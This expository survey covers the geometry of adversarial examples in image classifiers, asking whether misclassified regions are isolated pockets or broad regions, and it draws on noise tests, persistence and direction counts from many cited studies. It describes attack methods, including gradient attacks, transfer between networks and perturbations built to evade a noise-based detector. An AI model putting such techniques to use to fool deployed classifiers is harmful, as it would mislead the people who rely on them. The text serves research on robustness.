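# Whether adversarial examples are isolated or part of a large smooth region, and what the geometry of decision boundaries shows

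## What adversarial examples are and what it would mean for them to be isolated

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) gives it a wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, the network that had won the main image-recognition contest of 2012, labelled correctly, and adjusted the pixels until it labelled every one of them an ostrich. Serban, Poll and Visser, in *Adversarial Examples* (2018), trace deliberate evasion of classifiers to a 2004 paper on fooling spam filters. The 2013 work was new because the changes were so small, whereas an attacker in the early spam work might rewrite a whole e-mail.

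Researchers have disagreed ever since about how these inputs are distributed. Some describe rare pockets of error scattered among correctly classified inputs, while others describe a broad region of the wrong class whose edge runs close to ordinary images. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, pointed out that adversarial images would be much less worrying if they occupied isolated spots or very thin pockets than if they filled large, compact regions.

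### Images as points, labels as regions

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, these 784 numbers fix a point in a space with 784 axes. MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, consists of images this size. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so its space has 3,072 axes. Because every value is between 0 and 1, all possible images lie inside a box, and most points in that box look like static.

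A classifier assigns a label to every point in the box, including the static. A neural network does so by computing a score for each class and choosing the class with the highest score. The inputs that receive one particular label make up that label's decision region. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. If $f_i$ is the score of the correct class and $f_j$ the score of a wrong one, the difference

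$$F(x) = f_i(x) - f_j(x)$$

is positive where the network prefers the correct class, negative where it prefers the wrong one, and zero on the boundary between them. Both *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) and Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary through this zero set. It has one dimension fewer than the space it divides, as a coastline is a line on a two-dimensional map. The part of a wrong class's decision region that lies near a given correctly classified image is the misclassified region around that image, and its shape is what the dispute is about.

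Saying that two images are near each other requires a measure of distance. Euclidean length, written $\ell_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The maximum norm, written $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. Raising all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an $\ell_\infty$ length of 0.1 and an $\ell_2$ length of 2.8, whereas raising one pixel by 0.1 gives 0.1 on both. Neither measure tracks what people notice, a criticism that *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) makes of the maximum norm in particular. Most of the geometric work uses $\ell_2$. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_2$ length of 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each colour value by about 0.009, or about two steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

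### How an attack reaches the boundary

Szegedy and colleagues defined the attack as finding the smallest change $r$ for which the network gives $x + r$ a chosen wrong label, with all pixel values staying in the allowed range. Solving this exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the length of $r$ and a loss that is small when the network gives the wrong label a high score. They then searched for the weighting that gave the shortest successful change.

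The search uses the gradient, a list of numbers that records how fast the loss changes as each pixel value changes. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradient in a single pass. The attacker moves the image a little in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. The shortest change that reaches the boundary meets it at a right angle, because if it met the boundary at a slant, another point on the boundary would be closer to the image. An attack may miss the closest point, so the distance it finds is an upper limit on the true distance to the boundary.

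A single gradient step is often enough to produce an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$, using the sign of the gradient to choose the direction that increases the loss on the correct label. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a deep network's error rose from about 1% on ordinary digits to 89.4% on attacked ones.

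They also used the method for adversarial training, in which a network learns from ordinary images and from images perturbed to fool it, which are regenerated as it learns. This reduced the error on attacked digits to 17.9%. Later versions do better on harder data. Paiton and colleagues compared two networks with the same design on CIFAR-10. The naturally trained network, trained only on unmodified images, labelled 95% of test images correctly, but none when an attack could change each image by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 0.5. The adversarially trained network labelled 91% correctly without an attack and 65% under the same attack. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary, so studies of boundary geometry usually measure both kinds of network.

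### Pockets, broad regions and protrusions

The pocket hypothesis comes from two short passages in the 2013 paper. In the first, Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever find. In the second, they asked how a network could do well on a test set and still be wrong so close to every image in it. They suggested, as a possible explanation, that the set of errors might be "of extremely low probability" yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)". They added that they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

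Tanay and Griffin turned the analogy into a working classifier. It sorts real numbers into positive and negative, and gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier scores perfectly on any random test, even though there are misclassified rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number it gets right. However, the hypothesis doesn't explain why training would produce such a rule.

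The analogy cannot hold exactly for an actual network. The scores vary continuously with the input, so if a wrong class scores higher than every other class at some point, it also does so throughout a small ball around that point. The same holds for the correct class around a correctly classified image. Errors therefore have some volume, and every correctly classified image has some error-free space around it, but continuity alone does not determine how much. Szegedy and colleagues bounded how far each layer of AlexNet can stretch a difference between two inputs, and their eight bounds multiply to roughly 790,000, so they guarantee only a tiny error-free space. The analogy could still hold in a weaker form, with tiny regions of error at a small but positive distance from every image.

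Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, rejected that idea a year later. They argued that adversarial examples "occur in broad subspaces" and fill contiguous stretches along the attack direction, "not in fine pockets". This is the first clear statement of the broad-region hypothesis. Their main evidence was that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one network often fools another with a different design or different training data. If errors sat at very precise locations, two separately trained networks would be unlikely to share them. The 2013 data already suggested this. Examples made with the smallest distortion that fooled one small MNIST network fooled a second network, trained on the other half of the data, only 5.9% of the time. When the experimenters pushed the same examples about two-thirds further in the same direction, the figure rose to 43%, compared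 with 2.7% for random noise of that size. Moving further past the first network's boundary led deeper into an area that the second network also got wrong, which would not be expected if the errors lay in small, scattered pockets.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the broad region to networks behaving almost linearly. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. Changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even when $\epsilon$ stays fixed. Such a classifier has a flat boundary, and it misclassifies an image moved anywhere beyond that boundary.

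The causal part has held up less well than the geometric part. Tanay and Griffin objected that the score also grows with $n$, so the relative effect stays constant. They enlarged MNIST digits to 200 by 200 pixels and found that a linear classifier needed changes just as visible as before. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's output bends more often along the fast-gradient-sign direction than along a random one, the opposite of what near-linearity predicts. These objections don't imply that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets, because a region can be broad whether or not the network is linear. In Tanay and Griffin's own proposal, the boundary lies at a slant close to the data, which also puts a large region of the wrong class within a short distance.

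Others concluded from experiments that adversarial examples lie in broad regions. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) expected a network's "blind-spots" to be small and localised, so they tried to move adversarial images out of them by adding noise. This worked poorly, and they concluded that the blind spots were relatively large and locally continuous. Tabacof and Valle used noise more systematically and reached a similar conclusion.

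In the most recent large study, Paiton and colleagues say that their measurements contradict both the isolation of adversarial examples and another view, that "sharp boundary protrusions" cause them. A protrusion is a part of the wrong class's region that bulges toward a correctly classified image. They credit this view to *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, by Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), but the attribution is loose. Yu and colleagues never use the word "protrusion". They write of "low-density misclassified regions" and small "pockets" around natural images, and say that few directions lead to the boundary within a short distance. The closest they come to a protrusion is a two-dimensional sketch, which they call a cartoon. They also state that CIFAR-10 violates their assumptions, since their network for it tolerated only a tenth as much noise as their network for ImageNet, a collection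 of larger photographs. Paiton and colleagues worked on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, so their results do not test the 2019 claim on ImageNet, where Yu and colleagues held it most firmly.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a boundary shape that is similar to the protrusion but less pronounced. The boundary runs close to the entire set of training images and bends around them in shallow dimples, so a short step away from the set crosses the boundary.

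### Five things that "isolated" can mean

Much of this disagreement comes from using "isolated" to mean different things. A misclassified region may be called isolated because it has little volume, because few directions lead to it, because its boundary curves sharply, because it is not connected to the rest of its class, or because it never leads to images that people would relabel. A region can have some of these properties without the others.

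For example, a region of the wrong class could be a long thin wedge that comes to a point close to an image, widens steadily with distance from it, and extends to the edge of the box of permitted pixel values. To allow some arithmetic, we can treat the wedge as a round cone with its tip toward the image.

Adversarial examples could be isolated in the sense that they take up **little volume**. This can be tested by adding random noise to an image many times and counting how often the label changes. A cone that opens 45 degrees to either side of its axis looks wide in a drawing, but in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 it takes up less than one part in $10^{460}$ of a ball around its tip. Random noise would almost never land in the cone, even though it extends all the way to the edge of the box.

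Noise can also miss a very large region. A flat boundary at distance $d$ has half of an unbounded space behind it, but a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the shortest route reaches that boundary only after a distance of $d/\cos\theta$. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is so nearly perpendicular to the shortest route that it typically has to go about 55 times as far, if it heads toward the boundary at all. Adding noise to the original image is therefore a poor way to measure the region's volume. Adding noise to the adversarial example is more informative because it samples the region from inside. "Low probability" is also ambiguous here, because inputs may be rare among natural photographs, and so absent from test sets, but still fill a large volume.

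Adversarial examples could be isolated in the sense that only a few directions lead to them. To test this, researchers search for the boundary along mutually perpendicular directions and count how many reach it nearby. The directions that reach it nearby span what is called an adversarial subspace. At most one of any set of mutually perpendicular directions can enter the 45-degree cone. For fifty to enter, the cone must open by more than about 82 degrees to either side, which makes it almost flat. Finding fifty directions that reach the boundary nearby is therefore strong evidence against a thin spike.

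They are not evidence that near directions are common. Even that wide cone contains fewer than one in a hundred trillion of the directions in the CIFAR-10 space. Paiton and colleagues followed fifty perpendicular directions per image, while Yu and colleagues described a low density of directions, so both could be right about the same network.

**Sharp curvature.** The principal curvatures at a point on the boundary measure how much it bends along perpendicular directions of extreme bending. For a ball-shaped pocket of radius $r$ they all equal $1/r$, so a tiny pocket of this shape has large curvatures everywhere. The cone bends sharply at its tip but runs straight along its sides, so the curvatures depend on where one measures them. Low curvature does not rule out a pocket, since a small closed box has flat walls.

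In the most literal sense, an adversarial example is isolated if it has **no connection to the rest of the class** it is wrongly assigned to. The test is to look for an unbroken path from the adversarial example to an ordinary image of that class, with every point on the path carrying the wrong label. The cone is in one piece, however thin it is. Finding a path shows that the two points it joins are connected, but failing to find one proves little in so many dimensions. A cross-section, which is a line or plane cut through the space and coloured by label, cannot show separation, because patches that look separate within it may join outside it, like the two ends of a horseshoe where a sheet of paper cuts across them.

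The same caution applies to *Multi-attacks* (2023), the most extreme modern version of the small-cell picture. It shows that one perturbation, added to more than a hundred images at once, can give each of them a different label chosen in advance. *Multi-attacks* estimates the number of distinct high-confidence regions around an image as $N \approx C^{\,n_{\max}}$, on the order of $10^{100}$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $n_{\max}$ is the largest number of images that a single perturbation can handle. The formula, presented as a toy theory, does not account for paths between regions, so it does not establish how many of them join up further from the image.

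Adversarial examples could be isolated in the sense that moving further past the decision boundary never leads to images that people would relabel. To test this, one can keep moving an image past the boundary and look at the result. Tanay and Griffin built a case with a clear outcome, in which every image had noise in its left half, while the right half was black in one class and white in the other. Moving a black image toward the other class turned its right half grey at the boundary and then white, so people would have changed their label along with the classifier.

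A path out of an adversarial example may also lead into random noise and stay there, even in a very large region. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on MNIST, and it assigned 98% of them to some digit with a probability above one half. If the region also contains real images of the wrong class, some path reaches them because the region is connected, but it may be a winding path that no attack would follow. The shape of the wedge doesn't show whether the images along it look like noise or like real members of the wrong class, so the images themselves have to be examined.

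## Testing the neighbourhood with random noise

Researchers can add random noise to an ordinary image, or to the adversarial image made from it, and count the labels a classifier gives the noisy copies. Noise very rarely turns an ordinary image into an adversarial one, but many adversarial images keep their wrong label under noise stronger than the perturbation that produced them. A flat decision boundary would produce both results.

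### Noise around the original image

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, to every pixel value. In $n$ dimensions its length is nearly always close to $s\sqrt{n}$. Suppose that the boundary near an image is a flat plane at distance $D$. Whether a noisy copy crosses it depends only on the part of the noise that points straight at the plane. That part is a single random number with standard deviation $s$, however many dimensions there are, so the noise crosses with probability

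$$P = \Phi(-D/s),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

If a CIFAR-10 image lies 0.1 from a flat boundary, random noise of length about 1 will rarely push it across. The image has 3,072 dimensions, so the noise has a standard deviation $s$ of 0.018 in each direction. The boundary is therefore 5.5 standard deviations away, and about 1.5 noisy copies in 100 million cross it. A million random trials would probably produce no errors, even though the noise is ten times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation and the wrong class fills half of space. Doubling the noise raises the error rate to about 0.3%, and noise of length 5.5 raises it to 16%. A low error rate in noise therefore doesn't show that the wrong class occupies a small or isolated region.

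Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a related bound for noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta$. If a point in $n$ dimensions is a distance $D$ from a flat boundary, the probability that the noise pushes it across is at most $\frac{1}{2}(1 - D^2/\delta^2)^{n/2}$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

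The 2013 experiments that gave rise to the pocket hypothesis included linear classifiers, which have flat boundaries. Each of their decision regions is convex, meaning that it is in one piece with no holes or dents. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues needed an average distortion of 0.062 per pixel to fool one linear classifier on every training digit, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two deep networks. (Multiplying by 28 converts these to $\ell_2$ lengths of about 1.6 to 1.8.) A classifier without any pockets can therefore have adversarial examples as close as those of a deep network. The comparison is imperfect because two other linear classifiers, trained with a stronger penalty on large weights, needed distortions of 0.1 and 0.14. They also mislabelled 9.4% and 20% of ordinary test digits, while the deep networks mislabelled less than 2%.

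Random noise had little effect on the same deep networks. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, even though it was larger than the adversarial distortions. At 0.3, noise caused errors on 5% and 4.3% of digits. At 1, people could hardly read the digits, but classification accuracy was still 51%.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a problem in which they knew the right answer for every input. The inputs lay on two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and they trained a network on 50 million points to classify which sphere a point came from. The network then labelled 20 million new points without error. Next, they ran an attack that moved each point along its own sphere, which kept its correct label the same. The attack found errors at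 an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

These errors were rare, but some formed a continuous set. On one plane through the centre, chosen to contain two adversarial directions, the network mislabelled every point on the circle where the plane cuts the outer sphere. Errors could still be rare because, in 500 dimensions, even a band around such a circle has almost no volume.

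A simpler network in the same study by Gilmer and colleagues had an exactly ellipsoidal boundary, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where the $z_i$ are coordinates along its 500 axes. Such a network makes no errors if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$ (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients lay outside that range, but the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. A typical point has a small component along every axis, so the deviations cancel out. The boundary was smooth and connected, and no feasible amount of random sampling would have found an error.

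Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any classifier on this problem. If it mislabels a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, that is 0.10. The average distance is largest when the errors form a single cap, cut off the sphere by a flat plane, and scattering the same amount of error in pockets would reduce it. The limit does not apply to MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of digits at an average distance of 6.59. An actual convolutional network with 0.7% error had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so its error rate on ordinary digits did not require adversarial examples to be that close.

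In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) tested image networks with perturbations that fall between random noise and a full attack. They searched a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $n$-dimensional input space for the shortest perturbation that changed the label. If the boundary is flat, the shortest path to it has only about $\sqrt{m/n}$ of its length inside the subspace, so the search should reach the boundary at about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the minimum distance, or ten times when the subspace has 1% of the dimensions. Across four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the average measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction, even with 1% of the dimensions.

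A thin spike would fail this test because the best direction in a random 1% subspace typically makes an angle of about 84 degrees with the shortest route, so the region beyond the boundary must extend at least that far to the side. However, Fawzi and colleagues accepted any wrong label, so searches around one image may have ended in the regions of different classes. They also did not report results for single random directions ($m = 1$), for which their proof requires a much flatter boundary.

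Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the flat-plane formula in reverse. If a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies get a wrong label, a flat boundary must lie at

$$D = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

An error rate of 1% at $s = 0.1$ implies a boundary at distance 0.23, although the noise has a length of about 5.5 on CIFAR-10. For each test image, the distance predicted from the noise level that produced 1% errors was compared with the distance at which a gradient attack succeeded. The two distances were close for most images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The prediction was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose boundary was further away than its errors in noise implied.

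The prediction can be badly wrong for the nearest class, because misclassified noisy copies mostly fall into the class that takes up the most room, which need not be the nearest. When Ford and colleagues added noise to a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the copies were classified as "miniature poodle", which implied a boundary at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that class reached it at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any class reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

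Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. If a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies are errors, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The typical distance to an error reaches this maximum when the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat plane. It would be shorter if the same amount of error were split into scattered pockets. On five networks, the measured distances came close to the maximum, which favours a half-space over scattered pockets. The evidence is not conclusive, because the attack could have missed tiny pockets closer by.

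An adversarially trained network for MNIST was an exception. It resisted small perturbations better than a naturally trained network, but labelled only 78.2% of digits correctly in noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 96.9% for the naturally trained one. Ford and colleagues concluded that its boundary violates the flat-plane assumption. Earlier work had found that this network applies a threshold to the pixel values, which cancels small changes to them.

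For each image that a gradient attack could get misclassified, Sutton and colleagues drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls with 2, 5 and 10 times the radius of the smallest adversarial perturbation they had found for that image. They then counted the images for which at least one draw changed the label. The table gives their results for test images. The networks for the first three datasets each distinguished only two classes. Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing. The last column shows the result of the flat-plane formula with the boundary at the distance the attack found.

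| Dataset | Pixel values | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | Flat boundary, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% | 0.003% |
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% | 99% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% | 0.02% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 150,528 | – | – | 2.5% | practically 0% |

With noise five times the size of the adversarial perturbation, 2,000 random draws failed to change the label of most images. At ten times, the flat-plane formula predicts too many label changes in some cases and too few in others. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, noise changed far more labels than the formula predicts. The attack may have overestimated the distance to the boundary. If the true boundary of a CIFAR-10 image were half as far away as estimated, about five or six of the 2,000 draws would cross it. A boundary that bends toward the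 image would also increase the number of crossings.

On Fashion MNIST, random noise produced no errors for about two in five images. Overestimated distances cannot explain this, because a flat boundary at the attack's distance or closer would have produced an error for nearly every image. Around the images with no errors, the wrong class must take up less room than a half-space, at least at that distance.

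Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images moderately improved resistance to attacks, but Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement and a large loss of accuracy. The formula suggests why any benefit would be limited. To keep a flat boundary at least 0.5 away from an image, a network can mislabel at most about 3 in 10 million noisy copies of it at $s = 0.1$. But a CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise with $s = 0.15$ still mislabelled 22.5% of test images with that noise added.

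### Noise around the adversarial image

If an adversarial image lies just past a flat boundary, about half of its noisy copies keep the wrong label, whatever the strength of the noise. That share shifts if the boundary, averaged over all directions, bends mostly one way. If the image were in a pocket much smaller than the noise, or at the tip of a thin spike, almost no copies would keep the wrong label. The test can therefore distinguish a broad region from a small pocket.

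The result depends heavily on how far past the boundary the attack stopped. An image at depth $t$ past a flat boundary keeps its wrong label with probability $\Phi(t/s)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise along any one direction. With noise of length 1 on CIFAR-10, this probability is 50% at the boundary, 87% at a depth of 0.02 and 99.7% at a depth of 0.05. If the boundary is 0.1 from the original image, an attack reaches a depth of 0.05 by going 50% farther than necessary.

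Tabacof and Valle made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a linear one and a small convolutional network for MNIST, and a larger network, OverFeat, for ImageNet. They then added random noise with a variance from 1/32 to 32 times that of the attack's pixel changes, drawing 100 noisy copies at each level. Only noise considerably stronger than the attack's perturbation moved the adversarial images out of the wrong class completely. If these images lay in pockets no larger than that perturbation, much weaker noise would have been enough. The original images were even more stable, which would also be expected with a flat boundary if the attack stops soon after crossing it.

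The linear classifier is a useful comparison because its boundaries are flat. Weak noise returned more of its adversarial digits to the correct class than the convolutional network's, but under the strongest noise, more of the linear classifier's digits stayed adversarial. A flat boundary should produce this pattern, with the share of digits that stay adversarial falling quickly and then levelling off. The convolutional network's share kept falling, which suggests that its boundary bends around the wrong class and leaves that class less room.

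For most ImageNet images, either all the noisy copies kept the wrong label or all of them lost it. How far the attack pushed an image past the boundary can explain why its copies kept the label. OverFeat takes 146,523 pixel values, so noise as long as the attack's perturbation has a standard deviation of only 1/383 of that length in any one direction. An adversarial image past a flat boundary by 1% of that length would keep its label almost every time. But past a flat boundary between two classes, at least half the noisy copies should keep the label, so the images that lost it in every copy must lie where the wrong class is narrower than a half-space.

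In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) measured the same kind of stability with a quantity called persistence. An image's persistence is the largest standard deviation of the noise up to which at least 70% of its noisy copies keep the image's label. The table gives averages for a selection of their classifiers. The ImageNet rows cover attacks on photographs of goldfinches.

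| Classifier | Original images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer, weak weight penalty | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| MNIST, one layer, strong weight penalty | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 64 channels | 0.81 | 0.087 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

For the larger networks, adversarial images had lower persistence than the originals, which Bell and colleagues connect with a more curved boundary. The averages alone do not establish this, because low persistence may mean only that the attack stopped soon after crossing the boundary. Even when the boundary is flat, persistence is about 1.9 times the distance to it, so an adversarial image just past the boundary has a persistence near zero.

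For the one-layer classifiers, by contrast, the adversarial images were more stable than the originals because the attack pushed them far past the boundary. The distortions for the two classifiers in the table were 0.123 and 0.278 per pixel, about twice what Szegedy and colleagues needed for comparable classifiers.

Bell and colleagues have better evidence for curvature. They moved in a straight line from an image of a goldfinch to an adversarial version that VGG16 labelled "indigo bunting", another bird, and measured persistence along the way. If the boundary were flat, persistence would fall to zero at the crossing and then rise at the same rate on the other side. Instead it dropped sharply around the boundary, and they concluded that the boundary curves in favour of the original class. Because they compared points along a path, the result depends less on where the attack stopped, but it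 comes from only one pair of images.

While trying to build a detector of adversarial images, Yu and colleagues used two tests to compare attacks with two aims. The first test added Gaussian noise to an image and measured how much the network's class probabilities changed. The second counted the gradient steps needed to push the image into a different class. They ran both tests on ResNet-101, a deep network for ImageNet, with 1,000 images.

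When the attack was designed only to produce a wrong label, the noise test separated adversarial images from ordinary ones perfectly, because noise changed the model's predicted probabilities much more for the adversarial images. Yu and colleagues then changed the attack to also make the images stable under noise. After about 100 steps of this attack, the adversarial images were as stable as ordinary photographs, and they later became more stable than the photographs. But they had also moved further into the wrong class, so it took more steps to move them to a different class, and the step-counting test began to detect them.

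The same network therefore has some adversarial images that noise easily disturbs and others that noise hardly affects, depending on whether the attack also aims for stability under noise. The stable ones would not exist if the misclassified regions were only tiny pockets. In the worst case, a detector combining both tests caught only 49% of adversarial images designed to evade both, with pixel changes large enough to be visible in many images, while wrongly flagging 20% of ordinary images.

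### From error rates to volumes

Recent work has tried to express these ideas as volumes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the distance at which a flat boundary cuts a fraction $\rho$ off a ball of radius $r$. In high dimensions it is approximately

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{n}}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho).$$

A wrong class can fill a tiny share of the space around an image and still have a boundary very close to the image. In a ball of radius 1 around a CIFAR-10 image, a wrong class that fills 1% of the ball has its boundary at a distance of 0.042 from the image. Reducing that share to one in a million moves the boundary only to 0.086. To remove the wrong class from the ball entirely, the boundary would have to move to a distance of 1.

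*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) defines an "adversarial volume" as the volume between the boundary of a perfect classifier and that of the actual one. It assumes that this volume is very small because random noise would otherwise soon produce adversarial examples. The argument holds for the share of small perturbations that succeed, but not for the size of the whole misclassified region, since almost all noise of length 1 would also miss a half-space at distance 0.1.

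*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) proposes sampling points at random from a chosen part of input space and running an attack from each one. The proportion of points from which the attack reaches the boundary within a distance $\varepsilon$ bounds the volume of a band around the boundary. Scattered pockets have a lot of boundary for the space they enclose, so telling them apart from one broad region would also require the volume of the wrong class.

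## Counting the directions in which the boundary is near

Random noise rarely points toward the boundary. Researchers can instead search for directions that reach the boundary within a short distance, and count them. They require the directions to be perpendicular to one another, because otherwise a thousand slight variations of one attack would count as a thousand directions. Two groups have made such counts, but their numbers are not comparable because they used different rules. Near the same flat boundary, one set of rules can yield 25 directions while the other yields only one.

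### Directions that share the gradient

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, looked for the largest set of perturbations that are perpendicular to each other and each fool the network without exceeding a maximum length, called the budget. They assumed that the loss changes linearly near the image, which amounts to treating the boundary as flat.

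Suppose that a flat boundary lies at distance $D$ and the budget is $\varepsilon$. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ at an angle $\theta$ to the shortest route advances only $\varepsilon\cos\theta$ toward the boundary, so it gets there if $\cos\theta$ is at least $D/\varepsilon$. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines of the angles between one line and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If $k$ perpendicular perturbations all reach the boundary, then $k(D/\varepsilon)^2 \le 1$, and therefore

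$$k \le (\varepsilon/D)^2.$$

Tramèr and colleagues proved that the count can reach this limit, rounded down, provided the space has that many dimensions. The way to reach it is to spread the directions evenly around the shortest route, as the edges at one corner of a cube spread around the diagonal from that corner. (When they apply the result, they print the ratio upside down, but the proof is sound.)

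With the boundary at 0.1 and a budget of 0.5, there are 25 such directions. Each makes an angle of 78 degrees with the shortest route and reaches the boundary at a distance of exactly 0.5. Finding 25 near directions therefore doesn't show that the boundary bends toward the image. The count mostly reflects the distance to the boundary, since halving that distance quadruples the count.

On MNIST, with perturbations of length at most 5, they found an average of 44 directions per digit that fooled a fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable digits. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second, deeper network. For a pair of convolutional networks, an average of 15 directions fooled the first and 2 of those also fooled the second. A length of 5 is large for a digit, since the boundary of a linear classifier in the same study was only about 4 away in the direction of the nearest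 digit with a different label.

The transfer between networks fits another of their measurements. Along the attack direction, the boundaries of two separately trained networks were on average 0.32 apart, while the digits were 1.64 from the boundary of the network under attack. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap between the boundaries grew to 0.63, which is still much smaller than a perturbation of length 5.

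A flat boundary at a distance of 1.64 would allow only nine directions within a budget of 5, far fewer than 44. Averaging could explain part of the difference, because a single digit 0.35 from the boundary contributes 200 directions. The networks in the two measurements also differed in depth, which is another possible reason.

Before testing a perturbed digit, Tramèr and colleagues clipped it, resetting pixel values below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. Paiton and colleagues point out that clipping changes the direction of a perturbation. They repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST digits, and no pair of clipped perturbations was still exactly perpendicular. They found the same flaw in a 2018 study by He, Li and Song, which measured the distance to the boundary along 784 random directions.

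The effect is strong on MNIST because most of a digit's pixels are black. Clipping cancels any change that would darken these pixels and keeps the changes that brighten them, so all the perturbations tend to brighten the same pixels. On an entirely black image, two random perpendicular perturbations would be only about 71 degrees apart after clipping. The limit of $(\varepsilon/D)^2$ no longer applies to such perturbations, because any number of them can lie close to the direction of the shortest route to the boundary. They probably still span 44 dimensions, but 44 slightly different directions inside a thin spike could do the same, and right angles were required in order to rule out a spike.

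A malware experiment in the same 2017 study avoids this problem. Each input was a list of 1,000 yes-or-no features of a program. Tramèr and colleagues sorted the most influential features into separate groups of at most ten and switched on one group at a time. Because the groups share no features, the directions they define are perpendicular however the values are rounded. For 89% of the programs, at least one group fooled the classifier. On average, 42 groups did so, and 22 of those also fooled a second network. Flipping ten random features had no such effect. Tramèr and colleagues did not check whether the altered programs still worked as intended.

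They also drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by their 44 directions on MNIST. These fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time, which they took as evidence that adversarial examples fill that space densely. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the directions were combined with only positive weights, which they did not specify. If a perturbation of length 5 along each direction just reaches a flat boundary, every combination of that length with positive weights also crosses it. With random signs, only about one combination in six would cross, and half would lead away from the boundary. The 99% could therefore come from a flat boundary or from one that surrounds the digit.

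*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) extends the count to the maximum norm. It uses Hadamard matrices, square arrays of +1 and −1 with perpendicular rows, to construct perturbations that match the sign of the gradient as closely as possible.

### Taking the nearest direction first

Tramèr and colleagues also took the best direction first and then searched for the best one perpendicular to it, using an approximation of the loss that allows for some curvature. They found an average of 1.00 directions per digit. A flat boundary would give the same result, because every direction perpendicular to the shortest route runs parallel to the boundary and never meets it.

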